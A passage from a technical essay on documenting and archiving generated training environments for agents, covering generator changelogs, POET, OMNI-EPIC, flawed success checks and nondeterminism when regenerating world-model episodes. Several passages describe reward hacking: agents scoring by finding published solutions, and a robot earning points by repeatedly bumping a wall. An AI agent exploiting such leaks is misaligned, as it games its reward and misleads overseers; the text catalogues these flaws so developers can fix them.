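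*Evaluation Cards* (2026) has the most detailed maintenance section among the newer templates, with a changelog policy, a named owner, and predefined triggers such as a shift in performance or a changed model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends an "environment contract" listing the allowed actions, their limits, and how the software corrects an invalid action. For the warehouse, this would be a short list of keys and mouse ranges that stays the same across all worlds. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) adds a few security questions to datasheets.

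Some developers now publish lists of faults in their training environments. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of language models, includes a table of ways agents earned rewards without doing the task, such as finding the published solution to a programming problem. A "hack agent" searches the environments for more such leaks, and the developers repair them and run the agent again. Zarov and colleagues published a similar list, which includes a public set of programming tasks that exposed the correct fix in its version history and another that lacked the solution programs that 982 of its tasks needed.

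Zarov and colleagues group these faults by mechanism instead of by environment. This is also the right choice for generated worlds, because a judge that passes agents for standing beside their target can affect thousands of worlds, while a world that exists for two minutes has no history worth documenting. There appears to be no documentation template yet for environments that software generates during training.

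### A changelog for a generator

The changelog below applies the format to the invented run. Its thresholds do not come from any published standard. Before the first update, the team wrote version 1.0, which set a planned mix of 20% dark worlds, 50% bright indoor worlds and 30% bright outdoor worlds, and set aside 2,000 prompts for comparisons.

- Version 1.1 (update 520). The team replaced world model wm-3.2 with wm-3.3, in which objects stay in place for longer. Trigger: any new hash of the weights requires an entry, and a change of more than 4 points in the success rate requires a review. The same policy succeeded on 41% of the 2,000 prompts in the old model and 46% in the new one. The reviewer compared 100 pairs of videos, found that valves no longer vanish when the agent turns away, and approved the change. Assumption: dark rooms look the same in both models. Responsible: head of environments.
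- Version 1.2 (update 600). The mix of worlds shifted. Trigger: a shift of more than 10 points from the plan, which the software checks every 100 updates. The episodes that reached training were 8% dark, 58% bright indoor and 34% bright outdoor, a shift of 12 points. The prompts had not changed. Wm-3.3 draws unlit rooms almost black, and the blank-frame check rejected them, so the assumption in version 1.1 was wrong. The team corrected the check. Responsible: head of data.
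- Version 1.3 (update 700). The team replaced judge-2 with judge-3, because judge-2 often missed a closed valve in poor light. Trigger: an average change of more than 2 points, or a reversed order in more than 5% of pairs of episodes from the same batch. On 2,000 stored videos, judge-3 scored 6 points higher on average and reversed 8% of the pairs. The team kept the threshold of 50 and marked a break in the success chart. Responsible: head of rewards.

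A trigger should rarely fire by chance. With 2,000 episodes per model and a success rate around 41%, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.41 × 0.59 / 2,000), or about 1.6 points. The measured success rates of two identical models would therefore differ by more than 4 points in about 1% of comparisons. The test uses 4,000 episodes, or 0.4% of the run.

The shift in the mix is D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, where pᵢ is the planned share of category i and qᵢ is its actual share. Here D is ½ (12 + 8 + 4) = 12 percentage points. The software has to calculate D from the episodes that reached training, because the requested prompts matched the plan throughout. The interval of 100 updates between checks was also too long, since the agent trained for 80 updates with too few dark worlds. A check every 10 updates would have caught the problem at update 530.

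The judge needs two numbers because score shifts and reversed pairs affect training differently. If a new judge added six points to every score, the success chart would jump, but each batch average would also rise by six points, so every advantage would stay the same and the agent would learn what it would have learned before. Reversed pairs change which behaviour the update reinforces, and they can do this even when the chart doesn't jump.

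### How well developers fill in such documents

Too few Reward Reports exist to compile statistics, so the evidence comes from model cards and dataset cards on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models and data. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), about 67% of models there have a card, and the median card is about 238 words long.

The omissions from model cards are more worrying. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 cards and found that developers fill in the training section most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that over 90% gave the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 60% listed unsuitable uses. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models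 and Datasets* (2023) sampled 378 model cards and found that, on average, about 17% of the standard sections had content that fitted the heading. So developers mostly document technical details, many of which software could extract from configuration files, and neglect the judgements that only a person can supply.

Popularity may improve documentation. Yang (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, found that 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had every recommended section, compared with 7.9% for datasets with no downloads. The evidence is less clear for models. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found no significant difference between the most popular models and less popular ones, and described much of the information as vague.

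There is less evidence on whether developers keep documentation up to date, but it points the same way. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) notes that developers often fail to revise their documentation when they update a model, and that the revisions may not give users enough detail to anticipate changes in its behaviour. The Hugging Face introduction likewise criticises model cards and datasheets because developers complete them only once, at the start.

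### Objections

The most obvious objection is that nobody has to write these documents. According to the Hugging Face introduction, many of the most influential systems belong to private companies, so "the burden of documentation falls on the public". The blanks in the MuZero report suggest that outsiders can complete only part of a report. Incentives help a little. *What's documented in AI?* added detailed cards to 42 popular models, and their weekly downloads rose moderately, but a private training run has no downloads. A company can instead set its software to block any run that lacks a named owner, a stated goal and a list of known failure modes. Outsiders would still depend on the law or the company's goodwill for documentation.

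There is strong evidence that documents also go stale. Numeric triggers partly solve this, because software can calculate them from the log and open an entry without anyone having to remember. For example, a trigger on the reward formula would have caught the missing MovieLens entry. Gebru and colleagues argue against automating datasheets, since the purpose is to make the creators reflect. Triggers are compatible with that purpose if the software detects and measures the change and a person writes the reason and the decision.

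Templates also become outdated. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) proposes updating them to match the documentation practices of the most downloaded and most liked models. That would keep them current, but it might weaken them if popular cards contain as little information about limitations as the average card.

The most serious objection to these documents is that they describe intentions instead of facts. Gebru and colleagues concede that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), a study of about 500 models, found only a weak correlation between the completeness of a model's card and the model's performance, so a thorough document does not guarantee quality.

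But the log does not record intentions, and a precise statement of intent can be compared with the log. The team could discover that "20% dark worlds" was false from update 520 onwards only because version 1.0 contained a number. Almost any run would have fit "a wide variety of lighting". The date of the statement also matters, because a developer who writes down the goal after seeing the results can make any run look planned. Some precise, dated statements are still hard to check. If the developers claim that they chose the threshold of 50 because human reviewers agreed with the judge at that value, an auditor needs the reviewers' ratings to confirm it.

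## Keeping environments that are written as code

If the flooded warehouse were a program instead of a video, the valve would be an object with a position and an angle. One line of code would switch off the lights at frame 1,440, and another would test whether the valve was shut, so no judge would have to assess the frames. The environment's entry in the log would be a text file of a few kilobytes. Even if each of the 1,000,000 episodes had its own 8-kilobyte program, the programs would take up 8 gigabytes, compared with 38 for the episode logs.

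### POET and its family tree

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains a separate walker for each course. Eight numbers describe a course. Six set the minimum and maximum stump height, gap width and step height, and the other two set the number of stairs and the roughness of the ground. A seed then fixes the size of each obstacle within those limits. Wang and colleagues store the seed with the eight numbers so that they can reproduce the course exactly. At 8 bytes each, the eight numbers and the seed take 72 bytes.

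The run begins with one flat course and one untrained walker. While the walkers train, POET repeats these steps at intervals:

1. Once a course's walker scores at least 200 on it, which usually means that the walker reaches the end, the course may have children. POET picks eligible parents at random, shifts some of their numbers by a fixed step (0.2 for stump height, 0.4 for gap width) and draws a new seed, until it has 512 children.
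2. Each child starts with a copy of its parent's walker. POET keeps the child only if this copy scores between 50 and 300 on the new course. A lower score suggests that the course is too hard, and a higher one that it is too easy.
3. POET ranks the remaining children by novelty, N = (1/5) Σ ‖e − eⱼ‖, where e is the child's list of numbers and the eⱼ are the five closest lists among all courses admitted so far.
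4. POET tries every active walker on the child, both unchanged and after one training step there, and gives the child the best one. It then repeats the admission test, because the course may be too easy for the new walker.
5. If too many courses are active (the limit was 20 in the main runs), POET drops the oldest.

The paper describes the ranking in step 3 in two ways. According to the supplement, POET ranks children by novelty, but according to the main text, it admits those with the lowest scores first when too many pass the test. These rules can admit different courses. Only the generator's source code can show which rule ran, so it belongs in the archive too.

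Each course has one parent, so the courses form a family tree. The follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), describes an "ever-expanding tree" of challenges and solutions. The walkers have a more complicated history because POET also moves them between existing courses. In one run, the walker on a flat course had learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET created a child of that course with small stumps, where a copy of the walker gradually learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET copied the standing walker back to the flat course, so the flat course alone does not explain why its walker stands upright. That walker eventually scored 349 there, while a walker that kept crouching reached 309 after the same amount of training.

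Transfers like this were common. In the first of the three main runs, POET made 18,894 attempts to replace a course's walker, and 53.62% succeeded, so a full record would need about 10,100 transfer entries, each with the iteration, source and target. When Wang and colleagues switched transfers off, POET solved none of the courses they class as extremely challenging. They also needed the histories to give a rival method the same amount of training, because they added up the training steps along a course's whole line of ancestors, including transfers.

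POET's archive contains only courses that passed the admission test, so a researcher cannot tell from it whether most of the rejected child courses were too hard or too easy. Keeping all 512 child courses from a round would take about 37 kilobytes, roughly the size of one episode's log in the invented run.

### OMNI-EPIC: tasks written by a language model

Eight numbers can describe only obstacle courses. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes each environment as a Python program for the physics simulator PyBullet, which allows a much wider range of tasks. Many of these tasks would be pointless, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions, and nobody has a formula for which ones are worth learning. *OMNI* (2023), the project's predecessor, has a language model choose, on the theory that the model has learned from its training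 text what people find interesting.

The archive begins with three task descriptions. In each round, the software picks an archived task at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including ones that agents failed to learn. The language model receives these examples and describes a new task in words. It turns the description into code, with functions that set up the world, advance it, compute the reward, end the episode and check for success. If the code doesn't compile, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.

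In a separate prompt, the model then judges whether the finished task is interesting compared with the most similar tasks in the archive, and the software discards it if not. Otherwise a simulated R2D2 robot with six possible actions trains on it, starting from the policy that learned the most similar task. If the robot fails the success check, the model revises the program, for example by changing the reward or simplifying the world. If the robot still fails after a set number of attempts, the software archives the task as failed.

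Faldor and colleagues ran 200 rounds without training, treating every task as a success, and the tasks spread from simple courses to dodgeball, restaurant table service and conveyor-belt deliveries. They also did five shorter runs with training. In one, robots learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the model rejected one task as uninteresting. When the researchers withheld the failed tasks from the generator, it proposed similar ones again, and robots learned only 7. This comparison appears to rest on one run of each kind, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but it suggests that a generator needs a record of its own failures.

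Faldor and colleagues measured progress with a count adapted from *Enhanced POET*. The original count includes an environment if it is neither too hard nor too easy when it appears and the system eventually solves it. The adapted count also requires a model to judge the environment interesting. Calculating either count afterwards requires the date and result of each test.

The archive's labels depend on a success check that the language model writes itself. In a study with 50 participants who watched videos of the robots, people agreed with the check 72.7% of the time. Errors in the check spread because later tasks build on the ones marked as learned, and later robots inherit the policies trained on those tasks.

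### Newer generators

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses a language model to write levels for Craftax, a survival game. A level can change the map, starting equipment, combat rules and goal, but the game engine that runs it is fixed. The archive of levels is a directed graph in which each node contains a level's code, metadata and performance, and edges link parents to offspring. To choose a parent for the next level, the software looks for levels that the agent solves at least half the time and whose existing offspring it solves less than a quarter of the time. Among these it favours levels with a high p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This score is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and 0.09 at 90%.

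The agents' average return in the full game was 17% higher than with the best rival method, and they won some late-game fights that agents trained by other methods never won.

A level's code does not contain everything that shaped training. Mitsides and colleagues give agents a bonus for reaching a level's goal, because agents otherwise ignored the goal and collected the game's easy early rewards. The bonus is B = max(d, 2R), where R is the agent's return in the full game in the previous cycle and d is a minimum. If R rises from 10 to 15 (and d is small), the bonus for the same level rises from 20 to 30, so the log should include the bonus for every cycle. It should also keep old success rates, because the archive uses the agent's most recent ones, and explaining why the software chose a certain parent requires the rate at the time. The language model writes levels in the background while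 training continues, so the batch that a level joins may depend on how quickly the model finished. The log should therefore include the update at which each level arrived.

For language-model agents, an environment is usually a set of files and tools. *Endless Terminals* (2026) generates the starting files, task description and tests for command-line tasks with minimal human supervision. *SETA* (2026) produced 3,255 terminal environments from scratch and another 1,312 by altering existing ones. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) turns a plain-language request into a task specification, a tool interface and a scoring configuration for agents that do office chores and similar work. A validator checks that the result is feasible and consistent.

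*Terminal-Universe* (2026) rebuilds environments from stored trajectories. It replays the commands in a trajectory to restore the files the agent worked on, then uses an agent to fill in what the replay left out. This produced 37,300 environments. A stored trajectory may therefore be enough to rebuild a lost environment for further training. The rebuilt environment is weaker evidence for an audit because an agent invented part of it, so the archive should label it as a reconstruction.

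Most of these generators produce a world and then a test for it, and the two may not match. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, reverse the order. Their software draws the parameters of a mathematical problem, such as how much stock a shop should order each week, and solves it. Only then does a language model write the tools through which an agent plays the shopkeeper. The reward is

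r = (u − u₀) / (u* − u₀),

limited to values between 0 and 1, where u is what the agent earned, u₀ is what a simple default strategy earns and u* is the best possible result. If these are 760, 200 and 1,000, the reward is 560/800 = 0.7. The best result assumes full knowledge of the parameters, which the agent has to discover, so 1 may be out of reach. An auditor who has the parameters can solve the problem again and check every reward without trusting a judge. The team produced 3,300 environments for a few cents each, and the average score of the model it trained on them rose from 0.204 to 0.815 across five families of problems.

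| System | What it keeps or produces per environment | Admission test | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | eight numbers, seed | walker scores 50 to 300 | at most 20 active at once |
| Faldor and colleagues | description, code, learned or failed | compiles; model finds it interesting | 22 in one run with training |
| Mitsides and colleagues | code, metadata, success rate, parent | short run without errors | grows throughout training |
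| Shen and colleagues | solved problem, reference results, tools | runs; results agree with the solution where software can check | 3,300 |
| *ClawEnvKit* | task, tool interface, scoring rules | feasible, diverse, well-formed, consistent | 1,040 |
| *Terminal-Universe* | rebuilt files, agent-written test | solutions must pass the test | 37,300 |

POET, OMNI-EPIC and Dreaming in Code choose new environments according to the agent's results, so their archives are complete only when training ends. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) instead builds lineages of increasingly hard environments independently of the agent being trained. A developer could finish such an archive, and an accurate datasheet for it, before training starts.

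### Reading a program, and running it

Faldor and colleagues print the programs from one of their runs. In Task 25, the robot has to push a box against a wall two metres high, climb onto the box and jump onto the wall. In simplified form, the code works like this:

```
success:  the robot is touching the wall
reward:   +1 per step
          +5 when the robot starts touching the box
          +10 when the robot starts touching the wall
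          (plus terms for approaching and pushing the box)
end:      the robot has fallen off the platform
```

A reviewer who compares this code with the task description will find the flaw in a few minutes. The success check doesn't test whether the robot is on top of the wall. The box is one metre wide and stands on a platform ten metres wide, so the robot can drive around it, bump into the wall from the ground, and be counted as having solved the task. The reward is worse, because each new contact adds 10 points and success doesn't end the episode. A robot that backs off and bumps the wall ten times earns 100 points, while one that does the task as described earns 10 for reaching the wall. The fix is to add one condition, that the robot's body is more than two metres above the platform.

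Reading the code is less useful for Task 23, in which the robot has to knock over a tower of ten blocks until none is on top of another. The program subtracts the height of the lowest block's centre from that of the highest and reports success if the difference is at most one metre, the height of a block. When all the blocks are on the floor, the difference is 0. If one block still rests on another, their centres are exactly one metre apart, so going by the code alone, the program would report success although the task is unfinished.

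Simulated blocks rarely rest exactly on each other, because physics engines usually let touching objects overlap slightly or leave a tiny gap. If the height difference between two stacked blocks comes out as 0.9998 metres, the robot gets its 10-point bonus and the episode ends. If it comes out as 1.0002, the episode continues. Nobody can tell from the source code which will happen. A developer has to stack two blocks in the simulator and measure the difference, which may change with the next version of PyBullet.

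### What to archive besides the source

The episode log already lists the package versions, but because of cases like Task 23, the archive should also keep the simulator and the packages themselves. Otherwise they could be lost if nobody maintains them later, as happened with D4RL. The safest form is probably a container image, which packages the whole software setup. Images are much larger than source code. Giving each of 37,300 environments its own 500-megabyte image would take about 19 terabytes, so it makes sense to build many environments on one shared image.

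The project's own shared code is easy to forget. The programs that Faldor and colleagues print all import a base class for the robot from another file. One of them, a construction site, scatters debris at random when it loads. Its reset function, which starts each new episode, moves the robot back but not the debris. Unless the base class restores the debris, it would start a second episode wherever the first one left it. The second episode's seed and actions would then not be enough to regenerate that episode. The reset function also takes no seed, so the surrounding software has to set one and log it.

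Assets are files that the program loads, such as a model of the robot's body, textures and sample data. In Shen and colleagues' environments, they include the real-world document that inspired each scenario. The archive should contain copies of the assets, not just links, because the file at a web address may change.

The generator's prompt can explain oddities in the code. One printed version of the OMNI-EPIC prompt includes an instruction for rewards with a survival bonus: "ensure the episode only terminates when the agent fails the task". Task 25 has such a bonus, which is probably why success doesn't end the episode. The record should also include the language model's version and the examples that the software retrieved for the prompt. Retrieving the same examples later would require the same archive contents and similarity model. Developers who use a model with openly available weights,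 as Mitsides and colleagues did, can archive the generator itself.

Rejected programs, including those that never compiled, help explain the result just as rejected episodes do, so each needs at least a line in the log recording its parent, why it was rejected and any score.

Some environment programs call a language model while they run, for example to simulate a customer. The source code then covers only part of the environment, so the developer has to log the model's replies as carefully as they would log the frames of a video world.

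### When nobody has time to read the code

Most programs in a large archive will go unread because people are too slow to review them. At ten minutes per program, one reviewer would need about 550 hours for the environments of Shen and colleagues and more than three working years for the 37,300 of *Terminal-Universe*. The generators run with little human supervision for the same reason. A sceptic could object that unread code is no better than unwatched video, so the case for keeping the programs depends on what software can do with them.

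The simplest automated test is to run the program for a few steps. Mitsides and colleagues do this and drop levels that crash instead of repairing them, because repairs weren't worth the effort. Task 23 and Task 25 would both pass a crash test. *CLI-Universe* (2026) goes further, using one agent to write tests for a task and another to solve it. The software keeps a task only if it passes several checks, including a fail-to-pass check, in which the tests must fail before the solution is applied and pass afterward.

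Task 25 would also pass a fail-to-pass check, because the robot is not touching the wall at the start and is touching it after a genuine solution. To expose the flaw, a developer needs a near miss, an attempt that should fail, such as driving straight at the wall. A model can write near misses for thousands of programs, although it may overlook the same flaws as the model that wrote the environment. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* lists mismatches between instructions and tests as a common fault in generated terminal environments, so current checks evidently miss some of them.

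Another quick test is to add up the reward over a scripted episode. In one OMNI-EPIC program, the robot gets 10 points when a domino starts to fall and loses them when it lands, because the program counts a domino as fallen only while it is moving downwards and rewards changes in that count. A script that topples the whole row of ten dominoes would show a total of zero. A reader could easily miss this because the code appears to give 10 points for each domino that falls.

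After finding a flaw in one environment, developers can search the archive for others that share it. At 8 kilobytes each, 37,300 programs take up about 300 megabytes of text, which a laptop can search in seconds. After the discovery in Task 25, a developer could list every program whose success check consists only of a contact test, then use the parent links to find the environments descended from those programs. Developers can also search for violations of the generator's own rules. Task 23, for example, breaks the rule about survival bonuses because it gives one point per step and ends when the tower is down, so a robot can gain by leaving the tower alone until just before the time limit. For video worlds, a second model would have to review the recordings again for each new question.

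Text search finds only the code patterns that somebody thought to look for. A program that measures the distance to the wall instead of testing for contact would have the same flaw as Task 25, but the search would miss it. Rerunning the near-miss script on every program would catch it, provided that the archived programs still run. At one minute per program, this would take about 620 hours on one processor core, or two and a half hours on the 256 cores that Wang and colleagues used in 2019.

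## Whether a learned world model can regenerate the same episode

An archived environment program needs only a working simulator to run again, but a learned world model may produce a different video from the same prompt, seed and logged actions. Based on the evidence published so far, most video models produce identical output when rerun on the same machine with the same settings. On a different type of GPU, the output can drift far from the original within seconds.

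### How a small difference grows

A world model generates video in a loop, usually in chunks of a few frames. Let xᵢ be the i-th chunk, aᵢ the agent's actions during it, p the prompt and nᵢ the random noise for that chunk. Then

xᵢ₊₁ = G(p, x₁, …, xᵢ, aᵢ, nᵢ₊₁)

aᵢ = π(x₁, …, xᵢ, uᵢ),

where G is the world model, π is the policy and uᵢ stands for the policy's own random draws. *Rethinking Video Autoencoders for Interactive World Models* (2026) describes a loop with chunks of four frames, in which a key press at frame 1 first shows at frame 5.

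Many world models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it into video over several steps. *StressDream* (2026) points out that the initial noise governs all the randomness in such a model. The seed fixes the noise, so the recipe would fix the episode if the computation were exactly repeatable. But a GPU rounds its intermediate results, and the rounding can differ between two runs of the same model. If one pixel in x₁ comes out slightly brighter, the model computes x₂ from an altered chunk and x₃ from two altered chunks. A policy that is running live also sees the altered chunks and may press a different key.

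### Where the first difference comes from

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting first gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers in random orders.

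The order of addition usually changes with the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together. A GPU divides long sums among its cores, and the fastest way to divide them depends on how much work there is. On a shared server, the batch size depends on other users' requests. Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large language model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of such differences. A world model used for training has the same problem if it renders eight episodes at once for most of an update and three at the end, after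 the others have finished.

Changing the hardware changes the kernels. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same automatic tuning program on three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. The program chose the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 typical matrix shapes. The matrix units in these processors also round in undocumented ways that vary between generations. A software update can have similar effects if it installs a library version with different kernels.

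Sometimes the input changes unnoticed. The prompt template of Llama 3.2, a family of language models, inserts the current date. When a test by Cooper and colleagues ran past midnight, the date change alone caused up to 37.6% of prompts to give different outputs on different GPUs. *Vosti* (2026), a paper on deterministic inference, argues that the whole system has to be deterministic, because consistent kernels cannot help if the serving software passes them different inputs. Seeds have a similar weakness if a server draws all its random numbers from one stream, because an episode's noise then depends on how many episodes came before it. The software behind *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video-language models, avoids this by giving each test item its own random generator, which would also work for episodes.

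If the provider of a rented world model retires a version, the customer can no longer regenerate anything made with that version, even with a complete recipe.

### Measurements on images and video

The most detailed measurements concern still images. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six image models on three types of GPU, with the prompt and seed fixed. When they repeated a run with the same batch on the same GPU, every pixel matched. They then used SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images, to compare images a model generated alone with images it generated in a batch, usually of eight.

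| Image model | Number format | Average similarity, alone and in a batch |
|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1 | 16-bit | 1.000 (every pixel identical) |
| FLUX 3 Klein | 16-bit | 0.999 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 16-bit | 0.875 |
| HiDream-O1 | 8-bit floating point | 0.686 |
| Emu3.5 | 16-bit | 0.598 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 16-bit | 0.400 to 0.435 |

Compression can change how much batching affects a model's output. HiDream-O1 is unaffected by batching in one format and badly affected in another. Most of the images that batching changed were as good as the originals, but some were wrong. For example, Qwen-Image drew a scoreboard correctly when it ran alone but corrupted the digits when it ran in a batch. If the flooded warehouse contained a pressure gauge, a regenerated video could show a different reading.

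Emu3.5 and Janus-Pro build a picture token by token, and Conde and colleagues hypothesize that one changed token alters the context for all later ones. The other four models are diffusion models, which refine the whole picture at once. Video world models often combine the two methods, using diffusion within each chunk of video and generating each chunk from earlier ones, so errors could stay small within a chunk but still build up over an episode.

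A model's output can be stable under batching and still change with the hardware. Batching hardly changed FLUX 3 Klein's output, but its outputs on two types of GPU had a similarity score of only 0.699.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran several video models with the same seed in *Motion Without State*, a study of physics in generated clips. Four open models reproduced their five-second clips exactly, and a fifth, Cosmos 3 Nano, did so in 33 of 36 reruns. Wan 2.2 changed 0.2% of the pixels by at most 7 grey levels, which did not alter the measured path of the ball. Among the rented models, Seedance ignored the seed, and Wan 3.0 accepted one but did not reproduce the clip. These models generate a short clip from a picture and a prompt, without live actions, so a two-minute interactive world is harder to reproduce.

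Sundar, Hou and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement to that case in *Action Forcing*. Their world model, trained on footage from small delivery-style rovers, takes throttle and turning commands and generates half a second of video at a time. They ran it with identical weights and seeds on different GPUs and compared the average pixel value of the frames. The difference was 0.43 in the first chunk and 13.08 in the eighth, a thirtyfold increase in about four seconds. If the growth was steady, each chunk multiplied the difference by about 1.6. Growth at that rate can't last long, because even unrelated videos differ by a limited amount, but an episode in the invented run has 240 chunks. This test covered one model and one pair of machines, and the size of the effect probably varies a lot between models.

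### What exact repetition costs

Language models can already run deterministically, so that the same request always gives the same output. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers to a prompt about Feynman were then identical. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement. The guarantee covers one type of GPU and one software version.

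Estimates of the slowdown from deterministic kernels vary widely. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured a 63% slowdown for the deterministic matrix kernel. On their server, a single request for deterministic output among eleven cut the speed of all eleven by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its deterministic matrix kernels keep 95–98% of the standard speed on recent GPUs. This is the developers' own figure, and it covers only matrix multiplication, whereas the 56% is for a complete server.

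Gond and colleagues propose a method with less overhead. The server generates text at full speed, then recomputes a window of recent tokens under fixed conditions. If any tokens differ, it goes back to the last one that matched. For more than half of the requests, the server never had to go back.

Reproducing results across different GPUs is harder. Cooper and colleagues' kernels produced bit-identical results on the A100, L40S and H100 in all seven of their tests, and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than an earlier fix that only made matching tokens likely. The kernels cover the matrix layers, which do most of the arithmetic in a transformer, but not attention or normalisation, its other main operations.

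A developer who uses a language model as the environment can adopt these methods now. The same is not yet true for video, since Conde and colleagues describe batch-independent generation as an open problem even for still images. In their tests, repairing one operation at a time did not make the whole model consistent.

A developer who controls the server has a simpler option, which is to keep the batch size fixed. In tests by Conde and colleagues, changing the other prompts in a batch of eight mostly made no difference to a prompt's output. The generator could therefore always run eight worlds at a time, filling empty places with dummy episodes, and an auditor could later regenerate one episode alongside seven arbitrary ones. The recipe would have to include the batch size, which the usual list of prompt, seed and sampler settings leaves out. This method may fail for 8-bit formats that calculate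 a common scale for the whole batch.

### What a regenerated episode can show

| Type of regeneration | Test | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | every frame has the recorded hash | Did this recipe produce the frames the agent learned from? Does recomputing the update give the recorded weights? |
| Visually similar | the distance between the videos stays below a tolerance | Was the warehouse dark? Did the agent reach the valve? |
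| Behaviourally equivalent | many regenerated episodes give the same rates as the originals | How often did agents fail in the dark? Would this mix of worlds teach the same skills? |

Matching hashes are strong evidence that the recipe is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong, because a new driver or a different batch size could have caused it. *DiFR* (2025), a method for checking language model outputs, makes the same distinction. Testing for exact equality works only if the model, software and device are all the same; otherwise the comparison has to allow for some difference.

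A visually similar video is good enough for answering questions about the scene, except those about small details such as the gauge. It can't be used to determine why an episode earned 46 points, because the judge would be scoring different frames.

Behavioural equivalence applies to groups of episodes. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) found that changing the precision, GPU type or batch size of diffusion language models left overall accuracy almost unchanged, although individual answers varied. An auditor could therefore probably use regenerated episodes to estimate the success rate in dark worlds, but would learn little about episode 417,203. Equivalence on one measure also does not guarantee equivalence on another. Sundar and colleagues told their model to stand still in 32 scenes and repeated the test on other hardware. The amount of camera drift in each scene hardly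 changed (a correlation of 0.995), but the number of independently moving picture regions changed much more (a correlation of 0.50), falling from 19 to 1 in one scene. Regenerated episodes could therefore badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the agent practised among moving objects.

### A regeneration test

The best time to test which of these types a run supports is during the run, while the original GPUs and drivers are still in place. If the test reveals a missing setting, the developers can add it to the log for the remaining updates. No published standard covers such a test for world models. The procedure below adapts the controls that Conde and colleagues used for images.

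1. During training, the software computes a hash of each half-second of video, from the uncompressed frames that the policy received. This adds 240 hashes of 32 bytes, or about 8 kilobytes, to each episode's log.
2. After each update, it draws one of the 1,000 episodes at random and keeps that episode's uncompressed frames.
3. Within a day, it regenerates the episode from the recipe and the logged actions, with the same GPU type, software and batch size, and compares the hashes.
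4. If any hash differs, it records the first mismatch and measures the distance between the two videos for every half-second.
5. It repeats the regeneration on a different GPU type, to estimate what an auditor will get once the original machines are gone.

Over the run, this tests 1,000 episodes, or about 33 hours of video. If all of them match in step 3, the developers can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the run's episodes would fail to match under the same conditions, since (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If every tested episode matched during training and one fails two years later on the same setup, somebody should look into its record.

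The slightly altered Wan 2.2 clips and a video of a different building would both fail the hash comparison, so a measure of how much the videos differ is also necessary. A simple one is the average difference per pixel on the scale from 0 to 255.

The developers then need a tolerance, which they can set by comparing warehouses generated from the same prompt and actions but different seeds. If two such warehouses differ by 30 grey levels on average, a tolerance of 3 would accept only videos that differ by at most a tenth as much. At the growth rate that Sundar and colleagues observed, and assuming that their figures use the same scale, the regenerated video would exceed this tolerance after about two seconds. The test should therefore report how long the video stayed within the tolerance, such as "similar for 2 of 120 seconds", which is more informative than "failed".

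Developers should also measure how much a video generated from the wrong actions differs from the original. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) did this for several models by comparing generated clips with real recordings. In one experiment, the error roughly doubled when the models received the actions of another clip. On unfamiliar data, with actions from a clip of the same task, it rose by only 20% to 26%. A loose tolerance could therefore accept a video in which the agent did something else.

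The shape of the distance curve helps find the cause. A distance that is already large in the first half-second suggests the wrong seed, weights or prompt, such as a prompt whose template filled in a new date. A slow rise from almost nothing suggests rounding differences. If the distance jumps at frame 1,440, when the lights fail, the replay probably delivered the event text too early or too late.

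### Logged actions or a live policy

Open-loop regeneration feeds the logged actions to the world model without running the policy. In closed-loop regeneration, the policy runs again and chooses actions based on the new frames.

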